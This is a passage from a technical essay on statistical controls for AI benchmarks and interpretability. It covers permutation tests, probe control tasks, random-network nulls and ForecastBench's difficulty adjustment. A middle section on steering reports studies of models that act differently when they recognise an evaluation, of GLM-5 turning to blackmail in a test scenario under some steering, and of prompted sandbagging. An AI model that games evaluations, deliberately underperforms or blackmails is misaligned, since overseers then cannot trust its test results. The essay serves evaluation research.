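The model that favours C leads by 6 points on one item set and trails by 3 on the other. The change in answer key between the sets moved only one model's score, so the effect is a model-by-draw interaction, and comparing the models on the same items would not have removed it. The gap between real and shuffled scores is the same on both sets, at 2 points for one model and 5 for the other.

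These gaps can understate the share of items that a model knows. Suppose another model knows the answers to 10% of the items on the lopsided test and answers C to the rest. It will score 46%, only 7 points above its shuffled level of about 39%, because some of the answers it knows would also have matched a shuffled key. The gap is good evidence that a link exists but only a rough measure of its strength.

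### Items that must move together

A permutation test is valid only if every shuffled arrangement would be as likely as the real one if the link being tested did not exist. Messing requires this same property, *exchangeability*, of prompt wordings, and here it applies to whatever the evaluator shuffles. Items built from one template usually are not exchangeable.

Suppose the 200 items in the example come from 20 templates, each with ten items that differ only in names and numbers. All ten have the same correct option, and the model gives all ten the same answer. It gets 8 of the 20 templates right, so it scores 40%. If the evaluator shuffles the 200 correct answers one by one, p is about 0.01 and the score looks like skill. But the model had only 20 separate chances to be right, and this shuffle breaks up the groups of ten, so the shuffled scores stay much closer to 34% than they should.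 If the evaluator instead moves each template's ten correct answers as a block, about a third of the shuffled scores reach 40%, and p is 0.32.

Many benchmarks build items this way, including the Korean one that Han used. Questions about the same reading passage can cause the same problem. Blocks of different sizes are harder to shuffle because a block of ten answers can't replace a block of four. The evaluator can limit swaps to blocks of the same size, but this leaves fewer possible arrangements.

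Shuffling answers across different kinds of items is also a mistake. If a test mixes yes/no questions with questions that need a number, shuffling will pair many numerical questions with yes/no answers, and the shuffled score will be too low. Shuffling within each format avoids this. An evaluator can further restrict shuffling to items on the same subject, to test whether the answers fit their particular questions and not just the topic.

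### What different shuffles keep and destroy

Researchers also shuffle things other than answer keys, including parts of the model itself.

| What the evaluator randomises | What stays the same | What the shuffle destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | How often the model picks each option and how often each is correct | The match between questions and correct answers |
| Responses, dealt to the wrong items | The style, length and language of the responses | The match between responses and questions |
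| Training labels | The training examples and how common each label is | The relation between examples and labels |
| Network weights | The network's architecture | What the network learned in training |
| Direction of a push inside the network | The size of the push | Its intended meaning |

On a multiple-choice test, shuffling the key and shuffling the responses have the same effect, since only the pairing affects the score. With an AI judge, they can give very different results. A judge that knows the subject may ignore a wrong reference answer and grade the response correctly, so the score would stay high after the key is shuffled because the judge is doing its job. Shuffling the responses so that they go with the wrong items is a better test. If a judge still gives high marks to a fluent answer about tax law under a question about chemistry, it is rewarding style.

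After shuffling the training labels, the researcher has to retrain the system and repeat every other step. This can expose a mistake in the procedure. For example, a researcher who builds a classifier from a network's activations may use the test labels to pick the best of many layers. With shuffled labels, the same procedure will still beat chance, although there is nothing left to learn.

An evaluator can also shuffle the names of two models. Suppose models A and B answer the same 500 items and get the same mark on 440 of them. Of the other 60, A alone gets 38 right and B alone gets 22 right, so A leads by 3.2 points. For each item, the evaluator tosses a coin and swaps the two marks if it lands heads. In about 5% of such shuffles, one model leads by at least 3.2 points. Both marks stay with their item, so the test keeps the advantage of a paired comparison. If the items come from templates,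 one coin toss should decide the swap for all items from the same template.

### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who study the inside of language models often use a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text. If the probe can tell nouns from verbs, the activations must contain information about parts of speech. Like a benchmark score, the probe's accuracy depends partly on the sample of sentences. It also depends on how much the probe can learn by itself.

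John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to measure what the probe itself contributes. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept everywhere it occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags. Keeping the tag fixed matters because real part-of-speech tags mostly depend on the word, so a probe can do well by memorising each word's tag. If each occurrence had received its own random tag, memorising words would have been useless, and almost any probe would have done far better on the real tags than on the random ones.

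A linear probe got about 97% on the real tags and about 71% on the random ones. A small neural probe also got about 97% on the real tags, but about 93% on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang called the difference between the two scores *selectivity*. It was about 26 points for the linear probe and under 5 for the neural one. The neural probe's 97% is therefore weak evidence about the language model, because the probe could learn nearly any set of tags from the identity of the words.

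Low selectivity is a property of the probe and doesn't show that the information is missing. High selectivity supports the claim that the activations contain the information in an accessible form, but the language model may never use it.

### Networks with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, a hundred tests of pure noise will produce about five false positives.

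*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. It cites studies in which popular methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. Maps of the image regions that matter to a classifier could still look sensible after researchers randomised the classifier's weights, and a method for finding meaningful features found them in untrained language models.

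To remedy this, the paper uses a permutation test with random networks in place of shuffled answers. The test applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomised copies, then calculates p with the usual formula. The paper reports results for linear probes on three tasks, with 100 randomised copies for each.

| Probe's task | Model | What the null randomised | Trained model against guessing | Trained model against randomised copies |
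|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All weights | Every layer better | No layer significantly better |
| Part of speech of each word | BERT | All weights | Every layer better | Only the middle layers better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160m | All weights except the embeddings | Far better | Final layers better |

BERT is an older language model that researchers often use for such tests, and Pythia-160m is a small open one. On film reviews, every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer's score was statistically distinguishable from the scores of random networks that had learned no English. A random network's activations still depend on which words are in the review, so the probe can learn that some words are common in bad reviews.

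BERT may still encode information about sentiment. Its advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, and a test with more than 1,000 sentences might have found it significant. The paper gives a similar caution about parts of speech. Much of that information is already in the *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text when it enters the network, and it survives a pass through random layers. The comparison therefore measures what training adds, but it is a poor measure of how much information a layer contains.

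For the places, the null kept the trained embeddings and randomised only the layers above them. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end. The embeddings beat random guessing by about 100 standard deviations, and the final trained layers beat the randomised ones by about 25. If the null had randomised the embeddings too, the trained model would probably have had a larger lead, but it would have been impossible to tell how much of that lead came from the later layers.

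The paper lists several milder nulls, such as randomising one block of the network, using a partly trained version or rotating the activations at random. A null is useful only if it breaks something the score depends on. A rotation preserves the distances between activations, so an ordinary linear probe will score as well after it as before. Rotation is therefore no use as a control for that probe, though it is a sensible one for a claim about individual neurons.

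Even when an explanation beats random networks, other explanations may also fit. In an example from the paper, two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. A researcher who removes B finds that the network behaves the same and concludes that A produces the output. Someone who removes A will conclude the same about B. Both explanations would pass a test against random networks. To tell that both parts matter, the researcher has to force each part on separately while the input is off.

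### Steering and its controls

A safety score can depend on whether the model treats a scenario as a test. If the model behaves well only in scenarios that look artificial, its score depends on how artificial the scenarios in the draw look. Researchers have tried to remove this effect by *steering*. They run the model on two contrasting texts, such as one about an evaluation and one about real use, and subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then add a multiple of that direction to the model's activations as it runs.

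Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* has a section on using steering to inhibit the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. Summarising the experiments in *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua writes that the model had become more aware of evaluations during its later training, and that steering reduced how often this awareness appeared in its output. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* tested steering on a model that the researchers had trained to act differently in evaluations, so they already understood its behaviour. Steering made that model act as if it were in real use.

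The usual control is to steer the model with a direction that should be irrelevant. If this has no effect, the researcher can rule out that any steering of the same strength would have changed the behaviour. The Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute used such controls when it repeated Anthropic's approach on GLM-5, an open-weight model released in February 2026. In the test scenario, the model could blackmail someone.

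The controls also changed the model's behaviour, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post. One control direction came from two sentences that differed only in whether a woman put a book on the bottom shelf or the top one. Its effect on blackmail was about as large as that of a direction meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, but when steered towards the top shelf, the model blackmailed no one and often said it was in an evaluation. The effects were also irregular, and stronger steering sometimes reversed the effect of weaker steering.

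One possible explanation is that GLM-5's behaviour in this scenario is fragile, so many different interventions can change it in either direction. Another is that the book direction may be related to evaluations after all, since two sentences that have nothing to do with evaluations can still produce a direction that overlaps with one the model uses to represent evaluations. Researchers could check this by measuring the overlap, removing the shared part from the book direction and steering again. If the effect disappears, the overlap was probably responsible.

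A random direction is often an easy control to beat because it spreads the push thinly over thousands of directions, most of which the model may hardly use. In a model with 4,096 activations per layer, the overlap between a random direction and any particular direction is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016 on a scale where 1 means identical. Directions with related meanings can overlap far more. In a response to *Steering towards automated grading degrades alignment*, a reader found that two directions concerned with grading were very similar, perhaps because both mainly represent the presence of a grader. Directions taken from real sentences can share components like this, which makes them a harder and more informative control.

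Completely random directions aren't always harmless, though. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* describes research in which models could detect a disturbance in their own activations whatever its content, even when it was a random vector or noise. Detecting a disturbance might also make a model more likely to suspect that it is in a test, although this remains a guess for GLM-5.

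### A detector inside and outside the null band

A smaller 2026 study used random directions to check both a detector and a steering effect. The detector was a direction in Llama 3.1 8B, meant to separate prompts that present a question as part of an evaluation from those that present it as real use. The study measured the detector's success by the area under the ROC curve, where chance gives 0.5.

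Chance was too low a baseline for the detector, because random directions, prompt length and formatting features reached about 0.64. At layer 24 of the network, the detector scored about 0.99 on the kinds of prompt used to build it, but only 0.635 on new phrasings in a matched format, no better than those baselines. At layer 12, it scored 0.90 on the new phrasings. The detector at layer 24 had apparently learned particular phrases in the original prompts, and a researcher who chose the layer with the best score on familiar prompts would have picked layer 24.

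To test whether evaluation awareness causes *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming, the study prompted the model to sandbag and steered it along this direction. At layer 12, accuracy differed by 1.8 points between the strongest push one way and the strongest push the other. A comparison with 24 random directions of the same size gave p = 0.20, so by the formula above, four of them did at least as well. At layer 24, accuracy changed by 11.3 points, but in the wrong direction, and random pushes at that layer disturbed the model about as much. Without these controls, the change would have looked like a large effect.

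The direction detects how a prompt is framed, but the study found no good evidence that it controls sandbagging. A stronger push might still have an effect, because the pushes in the study barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts. With 24 controls, the p-value couldn't go below 0.04, so there was little room for a convincing positive result.

### Drawing conclusions from a control that isn't neutral

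Unrelated directions can serve as a baseline even if some have effects of their own, as long as there are enough of them. With one unrelated direction, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5. With 99, a target direction whose effect is larger than all but one of theirs has p = 0.02, however large that one exception is. The book direction is a good reason to distrust a comparison with a single control, but to judge how unusual the evaluation direction's effect was, researchers need the effects of all the unrelated directions, at strengths chosen in advance. Subtracting the average control effect from the target effect would be a mistake when effects reverse with strength, as they did in GLM-5.

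Steering along a direction with no obvious connection to blackmail can push GLM-5 into blackmail in this scenario, so its good behaviour there is not very robust, whatever the steering did inside the network. This is weaker evidence about ordinary use, where nobody adds vectors to the model's activations. The steering results also can't establish that the model behaved well *because* it recognised a test, since steering with a vector about bookshelves had a similar effect. According to Smith, the institute's team still thinks Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real gaming of evaluations, but wants more work before anyone relies on them. That seems fair, particularly since steering worked as intended in the model that researchers had trained to behave differently in tests.

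Another option is to keep the direction and change the model. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-9B towards one behaviour to see whether a second would appear. The second behaviour appeared in the model the researchers had fine-tuned but not in the original, so the direction alone was not enough to produce it. The fine-tuned model might just be easier to disturb, and steering it in random directions could test that. Each condition also had only ten questions. If a behaviour appears in none of ten answers, its true rate could still be as high as 26%. *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for routinely measuring side effects. It records how steering aimed at one behaviour, such as bias, shifts others, such as sycophancy.

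When the real result is no better than the controls, the experimental setup may be faulty. *Behavioral Couplings* checked that its direction for the second behaviour could produce that behaviour when used directly, so a bad direction couldn't explain the behaviour's failure to appear elsewhere. The sandbagging study had a similar check, which stopped the experiment when the model scored exactly zero both when sandbagging and when answering honestly. The grading program had been comparing letters with numbers, so an answer of "A" never matched a key that stored the first option as 0, and every shuffled score would have been zero too.

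## Finding draw terms in public score tables

Most leaderboard readers have only the scores, so they can't rerun the models or shuffle the answer key. They can still test for an additive draw term if the table covers several models on several draws.

### Splitting a table into its parts

The invented table of four models and three draws is small enough to work through by hand. The draw effect is a draw's average score minus the overall mean of 61.25. The residual, in brackets below, is what remains after allowing for the model's average and the draw effect:

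**residual = score − model's average − draw effect**

| Model | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (0.0) | 66 (+0.5) | 54 (−0.5) | 60.0 |
| B | 64 (0.0) | 70 (+0.5) | 58 (−0.5) | 64.0 |
| C | 50 (−0.3) | 55 (−0.8) | 46 (+1.2) | 50.3 |
| D | 71 (+0.3) | 76 (−0.2) | 65 (−0.2) | 70.7 |
| Draw effect | 0 | +5.5 | −5.5 | |

The largest residual is 1.2 points, for C on draw 3 (46 − 50.3 + 5.5). The average score falls by 11 points between draws 2 and 3, so one constant per draw explains nearly all the movement.

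A *two-way analysis of variance* tests whether draw effects of this size could be due to chance. The variance of the three draw averages is 30.25, which multiplied by the number of models (4) gives 121. The squared residuals add up to 3.33, and dividing by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) gives a residual variance of 0.56. If the draws made no difference, 121 and 0.56 would be about the same. Their ratio is 218, and chance alone would produce a ratio at least this large about three times in a million.

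This calculation assumes that the leftover noise follows a normal distribution, but a cruder check doesn't. All four models did best on draw 2 and worst on draw 3. If the draws made no difference, each model's scores would be equally likely to rank them in any of six orders, and the chance that B, C and D all match A would be (1/6)³, or 1 in 216.

Another approach is to correlate two models' scores across the draws. If V(draw) is the variance of the draw effects and V(leftover) is the variance of interaction and noise together, the expected correlation is

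**V(draw)/(V(draw) + V(leftover))**

In the example this is 0.98, and all six pairs of models correlate above 0.99. But three draws are very few for this check, because two unrelated sets of three random numbers correlate above 0.9 about 14% of the time.

The models should also be unrelated. Two versions of one model may do well on the same draws because of a shared quirk, which is an interaction between model and draw rather than an additive draw term. A and B have identical residuals here, so they may come from the same developer. If they do, it's safer to count them as one row.

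A large draw effect isn't necessarily a fault in the benchmark. New samples of 100 items can easily differ in difficulty by several points.

### Checking that one constant fits every model

With one score per cell, an evaluator can't separate a full set of interactions from noise. John Tukey's test for non-additivity, from 1949, gets around this by looking for one particular pattern in the residuals:

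**residual = λ × model effect × draw effect + noise**

If λ is zero, a draw shifts the scores of strong and weak models by the same amount. In the example, λ is about 0.01, so the score of a model 10 points above average shifts about 10% more than the average model's. The p-value is 0.14, so there is no clear evidence against a purely additive effect. The same test gives p ≈ 0.008 on the logarithms of METR's old and new time horizons, which fell for weaker models and rose for stronger ones.

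Percentages can produce this pattern by themselves, because the same change in log-odds moves a score near 0% or 100% by fewer points than one near 50%. So λ tends to be negative when all the models score above 50% and positive when they all score below it. If the scores are spread evenly around 50%, these tendencies cancel and the test may detect nothing. Repeating the test on log-odds shows whether the percentage scale caused the pattern. The test is also poor at detecting interactions unrelated to a model's strength, such as one average model having been trained on the questions in draw 3.

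### Adding a null model as another row

An evaluator can add a program that always answers C. If it scores 25, 31 and 19 on three draws, rising and falling with the real models, the draws differ in something that affects even a program with no skill, such as how often C is correct. If it scores 25 every time, the draws probably differ in how hard the questions are, because difficulty doesn't affect a program that always gives the same answer.

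A flat row like this also lowers the p-value of Tukey's test, from 0.14 to about 0.0001, because the score of a system far below the others did not change. The constants of +5.5 and −5.5 work well for comparing these four models, but they would poorly predict how a much weaker model would do on draw 3.

### When the draws are decoding seeds

Decoding seeds should have no draw effect, since a seed that raises one model's score shouldn't tend to raise an unrelated model's score. If the scores of unrelated models rise and fall together from seed to seed, the seed probably determines which items or prompts are used, as it did in the Korean benchmark that Han audited.

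A draw term is easier to spot in a table with more models. In the running example of 100 items with one answer each, a score has a variance of 0.0024. If the seed also selects the items, two models whose item probabilities correlate at 0.9 share 0.0009 of that variance, so their scores correlate at about 0.38 across seeds. That correlation would be very hard to notice with two models and five seeds. With ten models and the same five seeds, the F ratio for seed in an analysis of variance would be around 7, above the 2.6 needed for significance at the 5% level.

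A quicker check is to score a null model, such as a program that always answers C. The program makes no random choices, so if its score changes with the seed, the seed has changed the items, the answer key or the order of the options. An unchanged score is less informative, because the seed could still have changed the prompt, which doesn't affect the program's answers.

Models' scores may also move together because the models all ran on a slow server on the same day. Running the seeds in a different order for each model would prevent this.

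### Forecasters who answered different questions

All these checks need models that share draws, but the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, has to compare forecasters who may have no questions in common. Every two weeks, it asks AI systems 500 questions about the probabilities of possible events. Half are *market questions* from sites where people bet on or predict the news, such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from records such as share prices and temperatures. The human comparison comes from superforecasters, who have outstanding records in earlier tournaments. They answered one set of questions in July 2024.

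The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. ForecastBench originally ranked everyone by their average Brier score. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an October 2025 post by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, explains that this worked until forecasters began answering different questions.

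For example, Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, a forum analysis of the benchmark's public data and code, that the superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on the 57 resolved market questions from their round, beating the market price, which averaged 0.1003. But over all the market questions resolved by August 2026, the price averaged 0.0769. A program that copied the price throughout would therefore have ranked above the superforecasters on raw scores, even though they beat the price on the questions in their round.

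Scores usually vary much more between questions than between forecasters. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), question difficulty accounted for 62% of the variance in performance. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) attributes 85.2% of the variance in its main data to the question and 0.5% to the model, although the second figure is very uncertain because there were only seven models. Most of this variation between questions would cancel if the forecasters being compared answered the same questions, but when they answer different ones, it directly affects the difference between their scores.

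### How the difficulty adjustment works

ForecastBench now corrects each forecast for the difficulty of its question:

**adjusted score = Brier score − question's difficulty + average difficulty**

For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute estimates their difficulty by fitting forecaster and question effects together. (A second leaderboard, for models without tools, uses this two-way fit for market questions as well. The October post doesn't mention the difference, but Dominus found it in the code and reports that the institute confirmed it.)

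Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result as a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

**Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √average score)**

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100 on this index, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The post first claimed that forecasters always do best by reporting their true beliefs. Readers objected that on a single question an extreme forecast can score better than an honest one, and the institute corrected the claim. Over hundreds of questions the distortion is very small.

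### A falling index for unchanged forecasts

In April 2026 the superforecasters' index on market questions was 80.3. By August it had fallen to 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts. Dominus traces the fall to the average difficulty that the formula adds back.

| | 9 April | 10–11 August |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' average error minus the price's | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Average difficulty | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
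| Adjusted score | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The market had done worse on the questions in the August pool, so the average difficulty was 37% higher. This added about 0.021 to every forecaster's adjusted score on market questions. The adjustment itself therefore put an additive draw term into the published score.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, supports this account in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, which gives the same 80.3 for April and a matching Brier score of about 0.039. The average difficulty in the institute's daily file, 0.076935, independently supports the August calculation because it reproduces the published index. The April average is less certain because Dominus worked backwards from the index and assumed that the −0.0173 had not changed. One more of the superforecasters' questions resolved in July, which would have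 shifted that figure slightly.

The superforecasters' overall score also drifted in the institute's posts, from 0.081 in October 2025 to 0.086 in March 2026, even though the forecasts were made in 2024. Some of that change may come from dataset questions that resolved in between. Their overall index was 70.9 on 20 April. *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a post by Lightning Rod, a company with its own entry on the leaderboard, reported 69.3 by early July. If the superforecasters' dataset score stayed the same, 69.3 implies a market index of about 75.9, close to the August figure.

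Adding the same amount to everyone's score can't change the ranking on market questions. It can't change the overall ranking either, as long as the leaderboard averages the two adjusted Brier scores before taking the square root. The April figures show that it does. The superforecasters had 63.9 on dataset questions and 80.3 on market questions. Averaging the underlying scores gives the published figure of 70.9, while averaging the two indexes would give 72.1. Murphy averages the indexes, so a shift in difficulty could reorder forecasters.

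The gaps between forecasters do change, because of the square root. The superforecasters' lead over the market price shrank from 3.99 index points to 3.34, although no one's accuracy changed.

The drift also doesn't explain why an AI system from the company Cassi overtook the superforecasters on market questions. In April the best AI index was 75.8, meaning its error was about 0.0025 above that of the market price. The newer Cassi entry's error is 0.0220 below that of the market price. With April's average difficulty, the entry would have scored about 81.5 and still been ahead of the superforecasters. Error relative to the market price is therefore better for comparing ForecastBench results across dates, because it doesn't include a constant that changes between them.

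### The score for copying the price

Forecasters on the main leaderboard can see a market price for each market question, so copying that price is a natural null model. A program that submitted the price from the due date would have an adjusted score equal to the average difficulty, and an index of 72.3 in August. The price in the prompt was ten days older, so nobody could have done exactly this from the prompt. On the same questions, the older price had an average error of 0.0843 and the later price 0.0767. Copying the older price would have given an index of 70.9.

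Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher than that score. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it and Cassi 5.7. Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the later price, correcting for the number of tests. The price was significantly more accurate than 442 of them and significantly less accurate than none. Without that correction, Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) were significantly more accurate than the price. Other people had singled out those two before the analysis, so their individual p-values deserve some weight.

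Seeing the market price helps a weak forecaster a lot. The institute runs its own models with and without it, and their typical index on market questions was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without. Even with the price, they did worse than if they had copied it. Bastani and colleagues had already found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and that it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that comparing models with humans can become circular in this way. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, though, since a good independent forecaster would often be close to it too.

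Vaticinus Research measured how much the forecasts improved a prediction that already used the price. Across 25 rounds, language models added about 0.001 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), and superforecasters added about 0.09 in the one round with human data. This large difference rests on only 23 people and 56 questions.

### Hard questions and easy ones

The adjustment is fair only if how much better or worse a forecaster does than the price doesn't depend on how hard the questions are. Dominus found that it does. When the price's squared error on a question was 0.10 higher, the average forecaster's was only about 0.067 higher, so subtracting the full 0.10 gives too much credit to forecasters who drew harder questions.

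The superforecasters had hard questions, on which the price's average error was 0.1003, or 0.0234 above the August average. For an average forecaster, the excess credit would be about a third of that difference, or 0.008, which is nearly half of the superforecasters' 0.0173 margin over the price.

Dominus argues that the effect on the superforecasters was much smaller, because strong forecasters' results depend less on difficulty. Dominus grouped questions by how close the price was to 50% and, using only the 90 strongest entries, found that correcting for the mix would change the margin from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in the superforecasters' favour. This suggests that the mix of questions didn't give them an advantage, but the correction doesn't account for how those questions turned out. With 57 questions, their round could quite possibly have contained more surprises than usual, which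 would have given forecasters who were less confident than the market an advantage that grouping by price can't remove.

Choosing questions with a better balance of difficulty can also penalise forecasters for knowing how common an event is. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which uses simulated worlds, gives a formula for this effect. Suppose a type of event happens 12% of the time on average, and a forecaster who knows only this says 12% every time. If the evaluator picks questions so that the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the forecaster's expected excess error is 1/12 + (0.12 − 0.5)², or 0.23. Always saying 50% would have an expected excess error of only 0.08.

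### The institute's checks and caveats

The institute tested the adjustment by simulating forecasters of known skill who answered different questions. According to Dominus, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the true one, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. Some simulations deliberately sampled questions on which the market's difficulty and the forecasters' difficulty differed. The adjustment is therefore a big improvement on raw scores, even if it isn't neutral.

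ForecastBench waits 50 days before adding new models to its main leaderboard, because early rankings are unstable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench Stability Analysis* compares rankings based on each model's first days with rankings based on its full record. The full record includes those first days, so some of the agreement is automatic. A stable ranking could also be consistently unfair to the same forecasters.

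The institute has disclosed the weakest point in the comparison. Bastani and colleagues noted that GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no dataset questions in common, so their relative performance on those questions was "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". For market questions on the main leaderboard, the link is the market price, so the comparison assumes the markets were as accurate in 2026 as in 2024. If they have improved, beating them by 0.0173 was easier in 2024 than it would be now.

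In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41). It also says that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. A high p-value doesn't establish parity, especially with 57 human market questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts are a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would provide more recent human forecasts.

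Asking people and AI systems the same questions at the same time avoids the adjustment. The forecasting site Metaculus does this every season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935).

### Other ways to compare scores from different questions

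ForecastBench's method is one of several. They make different assumptions, and all of them work badly when few items or models overlap.

| Correction | What it assumes | What goes wrong with little overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting each item's average score | Equally strong models answered each item | An item that only weak models answered looks hard |
| Two-way fit | An item shifts every model's score equally | Groups with no item or model in common can't be compared |
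| Score standardisation | The spread of scores on an item is a fair unit | The estimated spread is mostly noise |
| Item response theory | One ability explains success on every item | Estimates of difficulty are very uncertain |
| Anchors | The anchor performs equally well, or is equally hard, on both draws | One unusual anchor shifts all the scores |

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts each question's average Brier score when its systems have answered different questions. This can rank systems wrongly. Suppose systems A and B answer one set of questions with errors of 0.05 and 0.10, while C and D answer an equally hard set with errors of 0.12 and 0.30. The averages are 0.075 and 0.21. After subtraction, A has −0.025 and C has −0.09, so C looks best only because D is very weak. A two-way fit would solve this if at least one system had answered both sets. ForecastBench also leaves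 out null models and old models when it estimates difficulty.

*Score standardisation* comes from information retrieval. William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel proposed it in 2008 so that researchers could compare search systems tested on different queries. For each query they took the scores of a group of reference systems and calculated

**standardised score = (score − reference systems' average)/reference systems' standard deviation**

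They then converted the result to a scale from 0 to 1. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) normalises forecasters' Brier scores question by question for much the same reason.

Dividing by each query's standard deviation can change a ranking even when every system answered the same items. Suppose one system beats another by 0.10 on a query where the standard deviation is 0.20, and loses by 0.06 on a query where it is 0.05. The first system leads by 0.02 on the raw average. After standardisation, it wins by 0.5 on one query and loses by 1.2 on the other, so it trails on average. This may be desirable, because queries with widely spread scores no longer dominate the average, but it requires a reliable estimate of the standard deviation. With five reference systems, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If all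 five get the same score, the formula divides by zero.

*Item response theory*, from educational testing, estimates models and items together. A common version adds a discrimination parameter to the Stanford chapter's equation:

**log-odds of a right answer = discrimination × (ability − difficulty)**

An item with high discrimination sharply separates strong models from weak ones. *An IRT forecasting model* applies this idea to probability forecasts, because people's average Brier scores depend on which events they choose to forecast.

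Schools can estimate these parameters from thousands of students, but a benchmark may have only ten models. Even if all ten have an ability close to an item's difficulty and the discrimination is known to be 1, the standard error of that difficulty is 1/√(10 × 0.25), or 0.63 in log-odds. For a model with an even chance of solving the item, an error that large changes the predicted success rate by about 15 percentage points. If every model solves the item, its difficulty has no finite estimate. Estimating discrimination takes even more data. When *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency* checked whether the parameters were stable over a month, it fixed discrimination at 1 for every item because the sample was too small to estimate it.

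Two separate fits also have different zero points, so their scales have to be linked. Suppose three anchor items have difficulties of −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 in one fit and −1.1, −0.4 and 0.3 in the other. Each is 0.6 lower in the second fit, so adding 0.6 to every difficulty and ability in that fit puts both on one scale. If the third item had leaked before the second test and its difficulty had fallen to −1.5, the average difference would be 1.2, and adding that would make every ability from the second test 0.6 too high. The median difference would still be 0.6, but only because the other two anchors were sound.

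The same method can link whole benchmarks through models that have taken several of them. *FrontierFinance* (2026) instead links questions without using models' scores. AI judges compared 227 questions from other benchmarks with anchor questions from the developer's own collection and decided which question was harder in each of 6,810 pairs. This works even if no model has answered both sets, but it measures how hard the questions look to the judges, and a question that looks hard may be easy for a model with the right tool.

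Murphy's results show how much can depend on the anchor. They include unadjusted Brier Indexes for two ForecastBench rounds, with 100 market questions from each. Two systems, Grok 4.20 and Foresight-32B, each took part in only one round.

| Forecaster | October 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 81.4 | 81.6 |
| BLF, Murphy's own system | 81.3 | 86.7 |
| Cassi | 80.1 | 84.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 79.5 | – |
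| Foresight-32B | – | 81.0 |

The November questions look 4 or 5 points easier judging by BLF and Cassi alone, but the score for the price, which serves as the null row, hardly changed. Foresight is 1.3 points better than Grok with the price as the anchor, but Grok is 2.6 points better with Cassi as the anchor and 3.9 points better with BLF. ForecastBench's own adjusted scores in April were almost level, at 75.2 for Grok and 74.9 for Foresight, each with an interval of roughly 4 to 5 points on either side.
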